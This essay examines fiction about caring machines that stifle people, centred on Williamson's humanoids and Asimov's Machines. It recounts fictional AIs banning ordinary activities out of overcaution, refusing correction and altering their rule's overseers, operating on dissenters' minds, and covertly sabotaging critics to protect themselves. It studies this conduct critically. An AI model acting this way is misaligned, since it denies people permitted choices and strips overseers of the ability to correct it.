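# Fiction about benevolent machines that stifle the people they care for, from "With Folded Hands" onward

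## What makes a caring machine stifling, and the stories before 1947

A stifling benevolent machine is a fictional machine that sincerely pursues human good, succeeds by its own measure, and destroys something valuable that the measure leaves out. The best-known examples are the humanoids in Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", which Astounding Science Fiction published in July 1947. They are small, black, courteous robots that follow a single rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Isaac Asimov wrote about related machines in the same decade. Later authors gave the caretaker near-unlimited power over the world or over people's minds, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have drawn on all these kinds of stories. The idea is older than Williamson, and his predecessors disagreed with him and with each other about what causes the harm.

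### A traffic stop and three conditions

An early scene in the novelette shows the humanoids at work. Underhill sells androids, the big, clumsy household robots that the humanoids are about to make obsolete, and his bank has just told him it will no longer finance him. Driving home in a rage, he goes straight through cross traffic. A police whistle sounds, he pulls over, and a humanoid comes up to the car and greets him by name. Like any policeman, it reminds him that drivers who ignore stop lights endanger human life. It then tells him that driving is "really much too dangerous for human beings". Once the service is complete, it says, a humanoid will drive every car, and once the humanoids supervise everybody completely, there will be no need for police either. Underhill asks what it is going to do about the stop light, but the humanoids do not punish anyone, and this one only asks him to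 drive safely in the meantime.

Underhill is about to lose the use of his own car, and with it a small part of his life that he ran himself. The humanoid never counts this as a loss. His complaint is still hard to state, because the machine is polite, it is right about the stop light, and it may well be right that fewer people would die if it did the driving.

Machines of this kind meet three conditions: sincerity, success and omission. A machine is sincere, with or without feelings, if human good is its goal and not a route to some other goal. The test is whether the care would stop if it no longer served another goal. Underhill spends his first day with the humanoids looking for a catch. He searches their showroom for a hidden salesman, and when they ask him to sign over his property he calls it blackmail. But there is no catch, and they want the business because they have found that taking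 over businesses is the most efficient way to introduce their service.

Success means that the machine does well on its own terms. The humanoids claim to have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets, and the customers in Underhill's town seem to believe them. One woman, having seen a humanoid, wants a refund on her week-old android, though she admits it does everything the guarantee promised. One of Underhill's salesmen quits after his new humanoid tells him he no longer needs to work. In a story about malfunction, a better machine would solve the problem, but here it makes things worse.

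Under the omission condition, the machine's success becomes a loss because its measure leaves out something people value. In the traffic scene, it leaves out the freedom to take one's own risks. The condition does not settle which values count. If they are the values people hold after the machine has influenced them, a machine that talked everyone out of wanting freedom would count as harmless. So the machine's measure has to be compared with what people valued before it arrived, or with what the reader values.

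The conditions exclude some related stories. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), as recounted in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a factory mass-produces artificial workers without feelings until one of its scientists tries giving them pain and irritability. They come to despise their masters and rise up. Rebel robots like these fail the sincerity condition because they do not want human good at all. Asimov disliked the plot and, according to *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006), coined the name "the Frankenstein complex" for it. An indifferent machine also fails the condition, because it pursues its own ends and people are merely in the way. S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929) comes close to this, with machines that no longer need humans to service them, design their own offspring and take over as the next stage of evolution.

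A tyrant who only claims to care is harder to distinguish from the humanoids, because both make the same speeches. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) gives a clear example. Under interrogation, Winston Smith guesses that the Party rules people for their own good, and his torturer O'Brien gives him an electric shock for the stupidity of the answer. The Party wants only power. Someone who exposed that motive would at least win an argument, but the humanoids have no such motive to expose, because they really do care.

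### Paternalism, objectives and near misses

Paternalism is overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. A daughter is being paternalistic if she hides the car keys from her father, who is sober and still a competent driver, because she is afraid he will hurt himself. If she hides them because he is drunk and might kill a cyclist, she is protecting the cyclist, and most people would judge her differently. The humanoid at the kerb moves from the second reason to the first within a few sentences, starting with the people Underhill might have hit and ending with the danger that driving poses to human beings in general, including Underhill.

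A machine's objective is the outcome its designers build or train it to bring about, which may differ from what they hoped for. For example, a satnav's objective might be to find the fastest route. If its owner hoped for a pleasant drive to the coast, a satnav that is working correctly could still send them down a farm track.

A near miss is an objective that captures much of what people value but omits or distorts something essential. Suppose a nursing home judges its staff by the number of falls. Fewer falls is a good goal, because falls are dreadful for old people. But the surest way to prevent them is to keep residents in their chairs, so the staff do that, and after some months there are fewer falls but several residents can no longer walk. Relatives would have complained within a week if the home had pursued something obviously bad, but here the home can show them an excellent record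 on falls.

That is also why a nearly right objective suits this kind of story better than a badly wrong one. Nobody would sign up for a machine that aimed at human misery, but the humanoids come with a free trial, no payment down, and an illustrated booklet in which a woman goes from stooping over a stove to lounging while a small black machine serves her. A nearly right objective isn't enough to stifle anyone, though, if people can turn the machine off, as they would a satnav with a silly objective. Williamson's humanoids are also paternalistic and have the power to enforce their judgment, so they override even the choice to turn them off. Earlier writers mostly used only part of this combination.

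### Forster: dependence without a directive

Kindly machines appear in English writing at least as early as 1863, when Samuel Butler sent a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler thought machines were evolving faster than any animal and would end up standing to humans as humans stand to horses and dogs. He thought man would probably be "better off in his state of domestication". But as Taylor and Dorin explain, Butler's machines would be kind because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. They would care for people as a farmer cares for cattle, so their care would not be sincere. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler was gloomier. He worried that machines would level out differences in human strength until the body had nothing left to select for and the race degenerated.

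E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, which is easy to see in "The Machine Stops" (1909), his only work of science fiction. People live underground, each in a private room, where the Machine meets every bodily need and leaves them free to exchange ideas, mostly about the world before the Machine. They have become physically feeble. Vashti, who lectures on music from her armchair, finds it faintly indecent that her son Kuno wants to see her in person and to walk on the earth's surface. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine, but eventually it falls into disrepair itself. No one understands the Machine as a whole, so no one can fix it, and everyone in the underground city dies.

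The story meets the three conditions unevenly. It fully meets omission, since the Machine supplies everything except strength, touch and first-hand experience. It meets success for generations, but then the Machine fails badly. Sincerity is missing because Forster gives the Machine no aim of its own, though the people have begun to pray to it. They are ruined by enfeeblement, the loss of skill and control through reliance on machines that do everything, which can happen without a directive.

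Forster complains both that such a life is fragile and that it is impoverished. The breakdown is a terrific ending, but it blurs the two complaints, since a reader could conclude that the Machine only needed better maintenance. Kuno objects long before anything breaks, which suggests that Forster cared more about the impoverishment. Williamson separated the two complaints by removing the breakdown. His humanoids are the limbs of one great brain that "never dies or sleeps or forgets", so anyone who dislikes life under them has to object to a machine that is working properly.

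### Huxley: contentment by human hands

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) the caretakers are people. Ten World Controllers govern a planet on which technicians grow babies in bottles, sort them into castes before birth, and train them in infancy and in their sleep to like the lives they are going to lead. Soma, a drug with no hangover, relieves any remaining unhappiness. Machines do much of the work but make none of the decisions. The Controllers could automate more of the work but choose not to. One of them, Mustapha Mond, explains that they once tried a four-hour working day across Ireland, but it led to unrest and higher consumption of soma, so they went back to longer hours. Huxley's rulers ration the kind of leisure that Forster's people have, sitting in armchairs all day, because they consider it a threat to contentment.

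Mond meets the condition of sincerity about as well as any ruler in fiction. He was a gifted physicist and gave up science to serve other people's happiness, which he calls a hard master. Success is nearly complete, and the government sends the few misfits to islands. Omission is complete too, but unlike Forster's and Williamson's caretakers, Huxley's knows exactly what the measure leaves out. Mond keeps forbidden books in a safe and can name the losses, which include great art, free science, religion, and love that hurts. He thinks happiness is worth losing them. When John, an outsider raised on a reservation with a volume of Shakespeare, disagrees and claims the right to be unhappy, Mond calmly lists the diseases and fears that come with it.

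The novel therefore meets all three conditions and lacks only the machine. It fits awkwardly with the others because a near miss is usually a mistake that one can at least imagine pointing out to whoever made it, and Mond has made no mistake that he would recognise. The novel also tests the weak point in the omission condition, since hardly anyone inside the World State misses what it has taken away.

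### Campbell: the caretaker that leaves

John W. Campbell's "The Machine", published in 1935 under the pseudonym Don A. Stuart, comes closest to Williamson. The blogger mporcius (2021) summarizes it in detail. The story is set in the early 22nd century, and the Machine has fed and warmed everyone on Earth since the 1950s. Most people lounge about and play games. A few have taken up the old skills as hobbies, among them Tal Mason, who has built a 1940s aeroplane from old plans and refined the fuel for it. The Machine forbids him to fly it because it is dangerous and he could use a perfectly safe automatic air car instead. Williamson wrote a similar scene twelve years later in Underhill's traffic stop.

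Then every device on the planet stops, and the Machine announces that it is leaving. It explains that a people much like humans built it on a distant world. Taylor and Dorin say its original task was to make better versions of itself, while mporcius says it was commanded to improve life for people, but both agree on what followed. The Machine took care of everything, and over the generations its makers lost the ability to look after themselves and began to worship it as a god. It concluded that its help was harming them, and left so that they would have to learn to live without it. It then came to Earth, where the same thing happened, and is now leaving for the same reason.

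Campbell's Machine meets all three conditions until it leaves. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, it decides that it has been considering the comfort of individuals when it should have been considering the life of the race, and it corrects this to its own disadvantage. In his introduction to a later collection of Campbell's work, Lester del Rey said that the story went against the wishes of readers at the time, who all looked forward to the day when machines would make everything easy.

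The Machine's departure is itself paternalistic, and it does not lead to a happy ending. The Machine cuts off the humans' food and heating without asking them, overriding them one last time for their own good. In an encouraging speech, it tells them that the race will survive even if many individuals do not. Many die, most people turn savage and some turn cannibal, while Mason and a capable minority rebuild a town in the north. "The life of the race" seems to be another goal that is almost right, since it leaves out everybody who froze. The cure also wears off. After a few generations the descendants of Mason's settlers drift south, where food grows on the trees, stop working, and start to worship the memory of the Machine under the name "Gaht". Campbell seems to have thought that easy living ruins people whoever provides it, which is a gloomier view than Williamson's and puts less blame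 on the machine.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Campbell wrote the nearest predecessor of "With Folded Hands" and, as editor of *Astounding* by 1947, printed the story. He had also printed Asimov's robot stories, and Asimov gave him much of the credit for the Three Laws of Robotics that govern them, which Asimov first spelled out in "Runaround" (1942). Stoddard gives the full wording. The First Law begins "A robot may not injure a human being" and adds a second duty, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm." Under the Second Law a robot must obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". Under the Third Law it must protect its own existence as long as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

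The First Law is stifling mainly because of the words "through inaction." A robot forbidden only to injure people could comply by doing nothing. The inaction clause also requires it to step in whenever it could prevent harm to anyone, however small the harm and however willingly the person runs the risk. Someone who wants to take a risk can order the robot to stand back, but that order falls under the Second Law, which the First Law overrides.

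Asimov addressed this difficulty in "Little Lost Robot", which appeared in *Astounding* a few months before Williamson's novelette. Researchers on a space station work near weak radiation that is harmless if exposure is brief. Their robots keep rushing in to drag them out, and the radiation destroys the robots. The company therefore secretly builds some robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause. Susan Calvin, its robot psychologist, is appalled. She points out that such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then not catch it. Removing the clause that makes the robots insufferable also makes them potential killers. Asimov treats this as an engineering puzzle and solves it by the end of the story.

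Stoddard argues that the Prime Directive makes the same basic points as the Three Laws in fewer words, but that the two writers drew opposite conclusions. Asimov saw a chance to improve human life, while Williamson saw a threat to freedom. Stoddard connects the split to American disputes of the time over government regulation. He may be right, but the machines also differ in reach. A robot on Asimov's space station can only fuss over the people in front of it. The humanoid that stops Underhill is controlled by a brain "which knows all that happens on many worlds", so almost any harm it failed to prevent would count as harm through inaction.

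## Williamson's humanoids and protection without exception

In "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, Underhill notices the humanoids' showroom on his way home one afternoon. By the following evening, humanoids are serving in the drugstore, running the trucking company and helping the police, and one is opening his kitchen door for him. All this happens without violence or lawbreaking. The rest of the story carries a single rule to its conclusion, and most of the steps look reasonable.

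### A takeover with paperwork

The free trial puts a unit in every home in the city, and the humanoids expect this to make most people glad to sign up. The contract looks just as mild, though it would give Underhill's property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. The humanoid that brings it calls it a legal formality and suggests that he consult his own attorney. It has also sent the bank a statement of the Institute's assets and a deposit to cover whatever the Institute owes in town.

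Underhill is free to refuse, and he does, but the humanoid tells him that he has no real choice because human enterprise is no longer necessary and the trade in household robots is always the first to collapse. Stoddard recounts that his refusal only leads to bankruptcy, and that a bank by then run by the humanoids seizes the business. Each signature makes the next refusal harder. The trucking company has signed, so humanoids deliver Underhill's last consignment of androids. His lodger, an old man named Sledge, is waiting for patent royalties, but his lawyers in the capital are closing down and can only send back what is left of his deposit. Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts the free trial while he is at work. Everyone who signs gets the promised service, but no one asks the townspeople whether they want to have no human businesses left.

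Humanoid Central, the single brain behind all the units, powers them from the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away. After one humanoid reads the business cards in Underhill's case, a different one knows who he is the next day. Individual units have no views of their own, so befriending one would be no use. Their link to the brain depends on rhodomagnetism, a force Williamson invented, which crosses any distance instantly. Relying on one brain also makes the humanoids vulnerable, and Sledge will try to attack it.

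### What the household loses

On the evening before the humanoids reach his house, Underhill mends the sagging screen on the kitchen door with a hammer and nails. He had wanted to build power plants as a boy. He enjoys working with his hands, and he is whistling by the time he finishes. A day later a humanoid opens the kitchen door for him, and the humanoids soon take away his tools because people injure themselves with them.

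Aurora is delighted at first because the new unit cleans, cooks and does her hair. Then the humanoids forbid her to cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, and to drive in the country, because human drivers sometimes have accidents. They take away needles because they are sharp, and sweets for the sake of her health. According to Stoddard, they even forbid novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. The Underhills' daughter Gay, who was going to be a great musician, loses interest in practising because she will never play as well as the humanoids.

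The humanoids ban novels because reading them might distress Aurora, so they must be counting psychological harm as well as physical harm. This counts against a popular explanation of what is wrong with them, given by the blog Adventures Fantastic, that they consider only physical harm. The humanoids don't count whatever she gains from reading about unhappy people. If they were more sensitive to psychological harm, she would probably lose her music and her friends as well.

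### Serve, obey, guard

Unlike Asimov's Three Laws, the Prime Directive does not rank its instructions, so the reader has to work out their order of priority from what the humanoids do.

The humanoids put protection above obedience. When Underhill tells the humanoid in his office that he prefers to run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself, it answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. He orders it out, but it stays until it has put the contract on his desk and finished explaining the terms. Humanoids do take orders for dinner, but they obey only within the choices that protection still allows, and those choices become fewer.

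The humanoids come to interpret service as making people happy. The Directive does not mention happiness, but they keep bringing it up, and one of them tells Underhill that they exist only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind. A waiter normally brings what the customer ordered, but one whose job was to make the customer happy might decide that the customer had ordered the wrong thing. The Directive does not mention freedom either, so the humanoids do not weigh it against protection. They treat it only as one of the things people happen to want, which they will supply if it is safe.

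At the kerb, the humanoid that stops Underhill reassures him that humanoids cannot injure any human being "unless to prevent greater injury to another". Read literally, this should protect him rather well, because the exception covers only preventing harm to other people and would not allow anyone to cut into his brain for his own good. Later in the story the humanoids do operate on people's brains for their own good, so they must be classing the operation as treatment, which a rule against injury does not cover.

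According to Schlock Value's blog post *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), which cites a science fiction encyclopedia, the story was the first in the genre to use the term "Prime Directive". *Star Trek* later made the term famous with nearly the opposite meaning, a rule against interfering in less developed societies.

### The weight of a benefit

A small calculation shows how this ranking works. The numbers are invented, and nothing in Williamson's text suggests that his humanoids do sums of this kind. Suppose a machine has to decide whether to let someone do something. The activity carries a risk r, which is the probability that it causes harm. The harm has a size h, and the activity brings the person a benefit b. The machine multiplies the benefit by a weight w, which expresses how much it cares about benefits compared with harms, and it allows the activity only if

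w·b > r·h.

Suppose Aurora has a 1 in 10 chance of pricking her finger during an evening of sewing, a pricked finger counts as a harm of 1, and the evening's sewing is worth 5 to her. The expected harm r·h is then 0.1. If she wears a thimble, the chance of a prick falls to 1 in 100 and the expected harm to 0.01.

| Weight w | Weighted benefit w·b | Without a thimble (r·h = 0.1) | With a thimble (r·h = 0.01) |
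|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | allowed | allowed |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | allowed | allowed |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | banned | allowed |
| 0 | 0 | banned | banned |

A machine with a weight of 0.01 is a dreadful fusspot. It values Aurora's pleasure at a hundredth of what she does, and it won't let her sew with bare fingers. But she can still deal with it. If she makes the activity safer, or shows that she enjoys it more than the machine had assumed, at some point the answer changes. With a weight of zero the answer never changes. The left side stays at zero whatever she does, and the right side is above zero as long as there is any risk at all, so a better thimble is no help and neither is a needle that pricks one finger in a billion. The machine bans everything risky, however small the risk. (Strictly, it would ban perfectly safe activities as well, since zero does not exceed zero. Suppose that it lets ties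 through, which leaves people free to sit still.)

The humanoids behave as though w were zero, but they aren't indifferent to pleasure, or they wouldn't bother with elaborate dinners and Aurora's hair. They seem to treat benefit as a tie-breaker, choosing the most pleasant of the options that are completely safe. That is why life under them is luxurious as well as empty.

Raising w would not fix everything, because it also matters what counts towards b. If the benefit of sewing is a finished dress, a humanoid can make a better one with no risk to anyone, and a machine with a sensible weight would still conclude that Aurora should leave it to the humanoid. Sewing is worth protecting only if part of the benefit lies in doing it herself. The same is true of Underhill's screen door. A higher w would have given Aurora back her needles and novels, but it might well not have helped Gay, who is free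 to practise her music but stops because she can hear how much better the humanoids play.

### The maker's exemption

Sledge turns out to have built the humanoids. Some sixty years before the story begins, on Wing IV, he discovered rhodomagnetism, which led to a war that wrecked the planet. Out of grief and guilt, he designed the humanoids to prevent anything like it from happening again. He had seen what people did with one powerful invention and did not trust them with another, so he built the humanoids to resist human control and gave them a Prime Directive that no one could ever alter.

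If the humanoids' brain had taken instructions from whoever reached it first, the next general on Wing IV would have had an obedient army of tireless machines. Sledge prevented this by blocking all changes to the humanoids' rule, which also meant that nobody, including him, could correct a mistake in it. That would have been fine if the rule had been exactly right, but it was only nearly right, and Sledge made it permanent before he had seen what life under it was like.

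The Directive would be hard to change even if Sledge had not engineered it to be permanent. Stoddard observes that it doesn't mention self-preservation, but that the humanoids protect themselves anyway, because otherwise they could not serve, obey or guard anyone. They have the same reason to protect the Directive's wording. If someone rewrote it so that people could drive again, some of those people would die in cars, and the present Directive requires the humanoids to prevent those deaths.

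Sledge, who invented the humanoids, exempted himself from their care. They have to leave him and his work alone, so he can keep a laboratory in the kitchenette over Underhill's garage when no one else may own a hammer. The exemption suggests he could see that the rule might be intolerable for at least one person. But it frees only him and gives him no authority over the Directive, and for nearly fifty years he has used his freedom mainly to flee from planet to planet ahead of his machines.

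Sledge builds a weapon in the garage to destroy the brain on Wing IV with a rhodomagnetic beam. Underhill, who trained as an engineer, helps him and for a while has something to do with his hands again. The plan is sound under Williamson's imaginary physics, in which the beam would arrive at once and rhodomagnetic effects weaken in proportion to distance rather than to its square. They fire the beam and nothing happens. The humanoids had known about the weapon and let him prepare it, because his exemption obliged them to leave him alone in his workshop. They were still free to defend Wing IV.

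The humanoids then take Sledge away and operate on his brain. When Underhill next sees him, he is cheerful and friendly, and he denies ever having made the humanoids, blaming the idea on his illness. Sledge was the one man who understood the machines well enough to explain to others what was wrong with them, and the operation has left him content with them. Such operations presumably helped the humanoids eliminate unhappiness on other planets.

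### Whether the humanoids are merely stupid

Some readers will feel that the story depends on the machines being stupid. Sledge wanted to prevent another war, and any sensible person would know that he didn't mean to protect people from embroidery. These readers will expect a brain that runs many planets to work out that people hate living like this, and that making them hate their lives harms them.

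The humanoids do seem to understand people, though. They know that a colourful booklet will win over a household, that a free trial will succeed where an argument would not, and that a bank will drop a customer if it sees a stronger competitor. They follow Sledge's plan closely enough to let it run. In the last scene, a humanoid drives Underhill home from his visit to Sledge. In a passage that Galaxy Press quotes in *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, the machine sees him shudder and asks whether he is unwell. Underhill knows what an honest answer would lead to, so he gasps that he has just found out he is perfectly happy, and adds, "You won't have to operate on me."

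The humanoids notice misery quickly and accurately, but they don't treat it as an objection to their care. If Underhill says that their care is making him wretched, they treat his wretchedness as a harm to guard him from, where a friend would see a reason to stop caring for him in that way. They could remove the cause by giving him back his car and his tools, but that would expose him to danger, so under their rule the correct answer is to remove the wretchedness surgically. More intelligence would let them detect his unhappiness earlier and operate more neatly.

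The objection is still partly right. If "harm" in the Directive meant what Sledge meant by it, a machine that understood him would have behaved differently, and it is fair to ask why such a clever brain follows the literal wording. Most likely, Sledge built it to, because he did not trust people, himself included, to say what the rule should mean. The brain may know what he intended and still have no reason to act on it, just as a tax lawyer may know what parliament intended but advise the client on what the statute says.

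Williamson leaves open whether the humanoid believes Underhill's lie. The lie is transparent, and a machine that can notice a shudder ought to detect it. Perhaps the humanoid is fooled, and so is stupid in one respect after all. Or perhaps it knows he is lying and is content with a man too frightened to complain. The story ends with Underhill's hands folded on his knees and nothing left for him to do.

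### The bomb and the crib

Williamson explains the story most fully in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), which draws on conversations from the mid-1980s. He said that he wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt people's imaginations, because he felt that technologies developed "with the best intentions" might turn out disastrously in the long run. His notes give the theme in one line: the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive. He started from an unfinished fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand gravity, heat, cold and radiation that would have hurt the man. Rereading it, he was struck by how inferior people are to machines in many ways.

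The finished story has a clear parallel to the atomic bomb, since Sledge is a physicist whose discovery, rhodomagnetism, devastates a world when people misuse it. But the horror comes from his second invention, the humanoids, which were supposed to make amends. They are dangerous even though no one can misuse them, and the precautions Sledge took against misuse make them impossible to stop.

McCaffery suggested that the story could also be about a child rebelling against a protective mother, and Williamson agreed. He had spent his first three years on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre in Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions, bears, kidnappers and the bulls that fought outside. His father built a crib, and she kept him in it too long, when he needed to get out and crawl. Williamson called the crib a psychological prison.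 He felt over-protected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them", and thought the experience had left him with a lasting distrust of benevolent protection.

The perfect-machine explanation is better supported than the crib. Williamson was consciously working on the idea of the perfect machine in 1947, and he had his notes. He saw the connection with the crib only much later, after two separate years of psychoanalysis, when he still called himself a Freudian. He can hardly have remembered much of his first three years directly. The crib is therefore an interpretation, though it is the author's own, and it fits the humanoids better than a story about a foolish mother would. The scorpions were real, and a mud floor with scorpions on it is a bad place for a baby. His mother's mistake was to consider the danger of the floor but not what a baby gains from crawling on it, and to keep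 making that mistake after he had outgrown the crib.

Readers with political interests have understandably claimed the story as their own. The Libertarian Futurist Society put it in its Hall of Fame in 2018, and Stoddard returns to his comparison with Asimov in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation written for the society. McCaffery asked Williamson whether the humanoids could stand for any protective arrangement that ends up confining people, from a seat belt to a whole society, and Williamson answered "Exactly." But he also told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control, and that Western societies had exaggerated the freedom of the individual. In a comment on the Galaxy Press page, a retired army officer recalls suggesting the political reading to Williamson, who seemed shocked, said "That's not it at all", and told him the story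 was about misused technology. The comment is one man's memory of a conversation decades earlier, and "misused" is an odd word for machines that do exactly what their maker built them to do. Still, Williamson seems to have disliked seeing his story reduced to a complaint about government, though he was happy for it to include one.

### The sequel Campbell asked for

Williamson wrote the novelette without consulting Campbell, who liked it and wanted a sequel. The sequel ran as a serial, "...And Searching Mind", from March to May 1948 and came out as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. Campbell had become interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments at Duke University on telepathy and related powers, and suggested Williamson look into them. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and told McCaffery that he had been halfway persuaded for a few days.

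The novel takes place about ninety years later on another planet. Clay Forester, a physicist, is running a secret weapons project there when the humanoids arrive. They end the threat of war and start to remove everything dangerous, including his research. When his wife Ruth, who is not a rebel like Sledge, complains of boredom, the humanoids give her euphoride, a drug that takes away her memories along with her worries. Monsen (2007), in a review of *The Humanoids*, describes the drug's users as reduced to the mental state of children. Euphoride serves the same purpose as the brain operation in the novelette but is easier to give to a whole population.

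Forester joins a small band of outcasts with psychic powers, including Jane Carter, a girl who can teleport across light-years. They had wanted only to destroy the brain on Wing IV, but now they want to amend the Directive with a clause that Monsen quotes. It would bar the humanoids from serving or defending a man "except at his own command" and from restraining anyone against his will, "for men must be free."

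The rebels' clause is the obvious correction because it protects the freedom that the original rule ignores, but it gives no weight to anything else. A man lying unconscious in a burning house gives no commands, so a humanoid that obeyed the clause to the letter would have to leave him there. It also could not restrain a murderer, who would certainly object, or stop an army, though the humanoids' maker built them to prevent another war. A better clause would have to separate the risks people run themselves from the risks they impose on others, and cover children and people who cannot speak for themselves. This clause does none of that, and the rebels mean to install it in a machine whose rules are very hard to change back.

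They never get the chance, because the humanoids capture and recondition most of the band, and Forester's own new powers will not work for destructive or hateful purposes. He meets the humanoids' maker, whom Williamson has renamed Mansfield without explanation, and who now defends his machines in a grandfatherly way. Forester is not convinced, so the humanoids alter his mind. He wakes thirty years later, free of what he now regards as misguided emotions, and sees no reason to resist. Jane Carter is going to the Andromeda galaxy to choose planets for people and humanoids to settle.

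Critics have disagreed ever since about whether this is a happy ending. Stoddard thinks one can read it as an endorsement of the humanoids or as grim irony, like the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Monsen finds it depressingly ambiguous. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Williamson, Jack*, suggests more hopefully that the humanoids may be contriving to force people to transcend their condition. On that reading, the restrictions are a sort of training, and those who complete it gain powers that no one can use for war.

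Williamson's comments do not settle how to read the ending. He told McCaffery that he had first meant the humanoids to master the psychic powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone completely. The last chapter would then have been a tragedy told by people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He said the published ending came out "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". He had seen reviews in some fifty newspapers, and no two read it the same way. Yet talking to Tibbetts in 1983, in *Wonder's Child*, he had said that ambiguity was not really bad. In both interviews he preferred the novelette, which he thought had said the same thing more effectively.

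The published ending has much the same events as the tragedy Williamson had planned. Forester is content at the end because the humanoids altered his brain against his will, so his contentment isn't evidence of whether they were right. The hopeful reading therefore depends on people who approve of the humanoids without having been altered. The chief one is Frank Ironsmith, an easy-going mathematician from Forester's laboratory who accepts the humanoids from the start. They impose none of the usual restrictions on him, and he helps them. If his approval is free and well informed, it is evidence in their favour. But he isn't a neutral witness, because he enjoys privileges that almost nobody else has, and by the end Ruth, with her mind restored, has left Forester for him. The grim reading seems stronger, although Ironsmith and Mansfield make it hard to be sure, and Williamson may not have been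 sure himself.

The novel's treatment of Ironsmith also changes how protection works. In the novelette, the humanoids restrict everyone except Sledge, whether they welcome the service or resent it, because cars and needles are dangerous to them all. In the novel, freedom seems to be a reward for having the right attitude. That suits a story about human improvement, but it makes the humanoids less frightening in one way and also more familiar, since human rulers have often given privileges to people who agreed with them.

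Williamson returned to the humanoids in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), about descendants of people who fled them and have survived for many generations at the edge of settled space. He told McCaffery that he was trying to work out an alternative to the earlier ending. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the ambiguity is gone by this point, and the humanoids' euphoria is now both mandatory and impossible to perceive.

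## How a duty to prevent harm becomes a claim to rule

Williamson's humanoids never argue that they ought to be in charge. They quote the Prime Directive and get on with it. Several other fictional machines do argue, and in much the same way. They are guardian machines, which reason from a duty to prevent harm to a right to govern. Written out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. The machine must prevent harm, including harm it would allow through inaction.
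2. People harm themselves and one another.
3. The machine predicts harm better than they do.
4. Restricting people's choices lowers the total amount of harm.
5. Losing a choice is not itself a harm.

If all five are true, the machine should restrict people's choices wherever that prevents harm, and since harm can start almost anywhere, it should be ready to restrict almost anything. It should also hold on to its power, because switching it off would let the harm back in, and so it ends up ruling people without having wanted to.

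The first four premises are at least respectable, and most parents accept all of them about small children. The fifth is easy to miss because a machine can hold it without stating it, by not counting lost choices as harm. The fifth also makes the fourth much easier to satisfy, because if lost choices don't count, a ban that prevents one pricked finger lowers the total harm.

Most of the stories rely on one premise, which differs from story to story. "The Evitable Conflict" depends on the machine's superior predictions, and Asimov's later Zeroth Law depends on whom the duty protects. In "Watchbird", the problem is what counts as harm and whether restrictions reduce it. The film *I, Robot* emphasizes human self-destructiveness. Colossus, like the humanoids, places no value on human choice.

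### The Machines' small mistakes

Asimov closed *I, Robot* (1950) with "The Evitable Conflict." In the story, set in 2052, four giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy, one for each of Earth's Regions. They are robots and follow the First Law. Unemployment and famine have ended, and war seems to have ended too. The Machines cannot force anyone to do anything, but people take their advice because it works.

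Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, sends for Susan Calvin because he has noticed small things going wrong. World Steel has made twenty thousand tons too much. A canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing less than they should, and a plant at Tientsin that grows yeast for food has laid men off. The Machines are not supposed to make mistakes, and Byerley fears that the old wars will return if they fail. No engineer can check them, because human mathematicians designed only the first brain in the series, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps. When Byerley's people ask a Machine to account for the surplus steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

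Byerley tours the Regions and finds the officials unworried. In the East he hears about Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant failed after a more efficient one opened in the same city. The Machine had allowed the rival plant and, oddly, had never warned him to modernise. In the Tropics an engineer called Villafranca took the blame for a cave-in on the canal and resigned, protesting that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. The company running the Almaden mines is selling out to local owners. Mackenzie, who runs the North, explains that nobody could get a Machine to accept false data, because it rejects any figure inconsistent with the rest of its data.

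Byerley finds that Vrasayana, Villafranca, at least one of the men at the mercury company and five directors of World Steel all belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by deliberately ignoring their advice. He plans to outlaw the Society and make every executive swear that he is not a member.

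In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Stephen Byerley suspects that the Machines' enemies are causing economic errors by disobeying them. Susan Calvin replies that disobedience cannot explain the errors, because a Machine learns from every result and corrects for it. If an executive always orders a tenth less steel than the Machine recommends, it can recommend 111 tons to get 100. She concludes that the Machines must be making the errors deliberately. They work for all humanity and not for any one person, so for them the First Law forbids harming humanity or allowing it to come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and nothing would disrupt the economy more than the destruction of the Machines. Their first duty is therefore to protect themselves, which they do by easing their enemies out of jobs where they could do damage. They do this gently. Vrasayana, for example, now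 works as an engineer in the new plant, for less money.

Calvin admits that this is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than Byerley's theory does. If she is right, both Villafranca and Vrasayana are telling the truth. Byerley's theory implies that Villafranca disobeyed the Machine and then lied about it, which is possible. But Vrasayana's ruin is hard to explain by disobedience, since his trouble was that he never received a warning.

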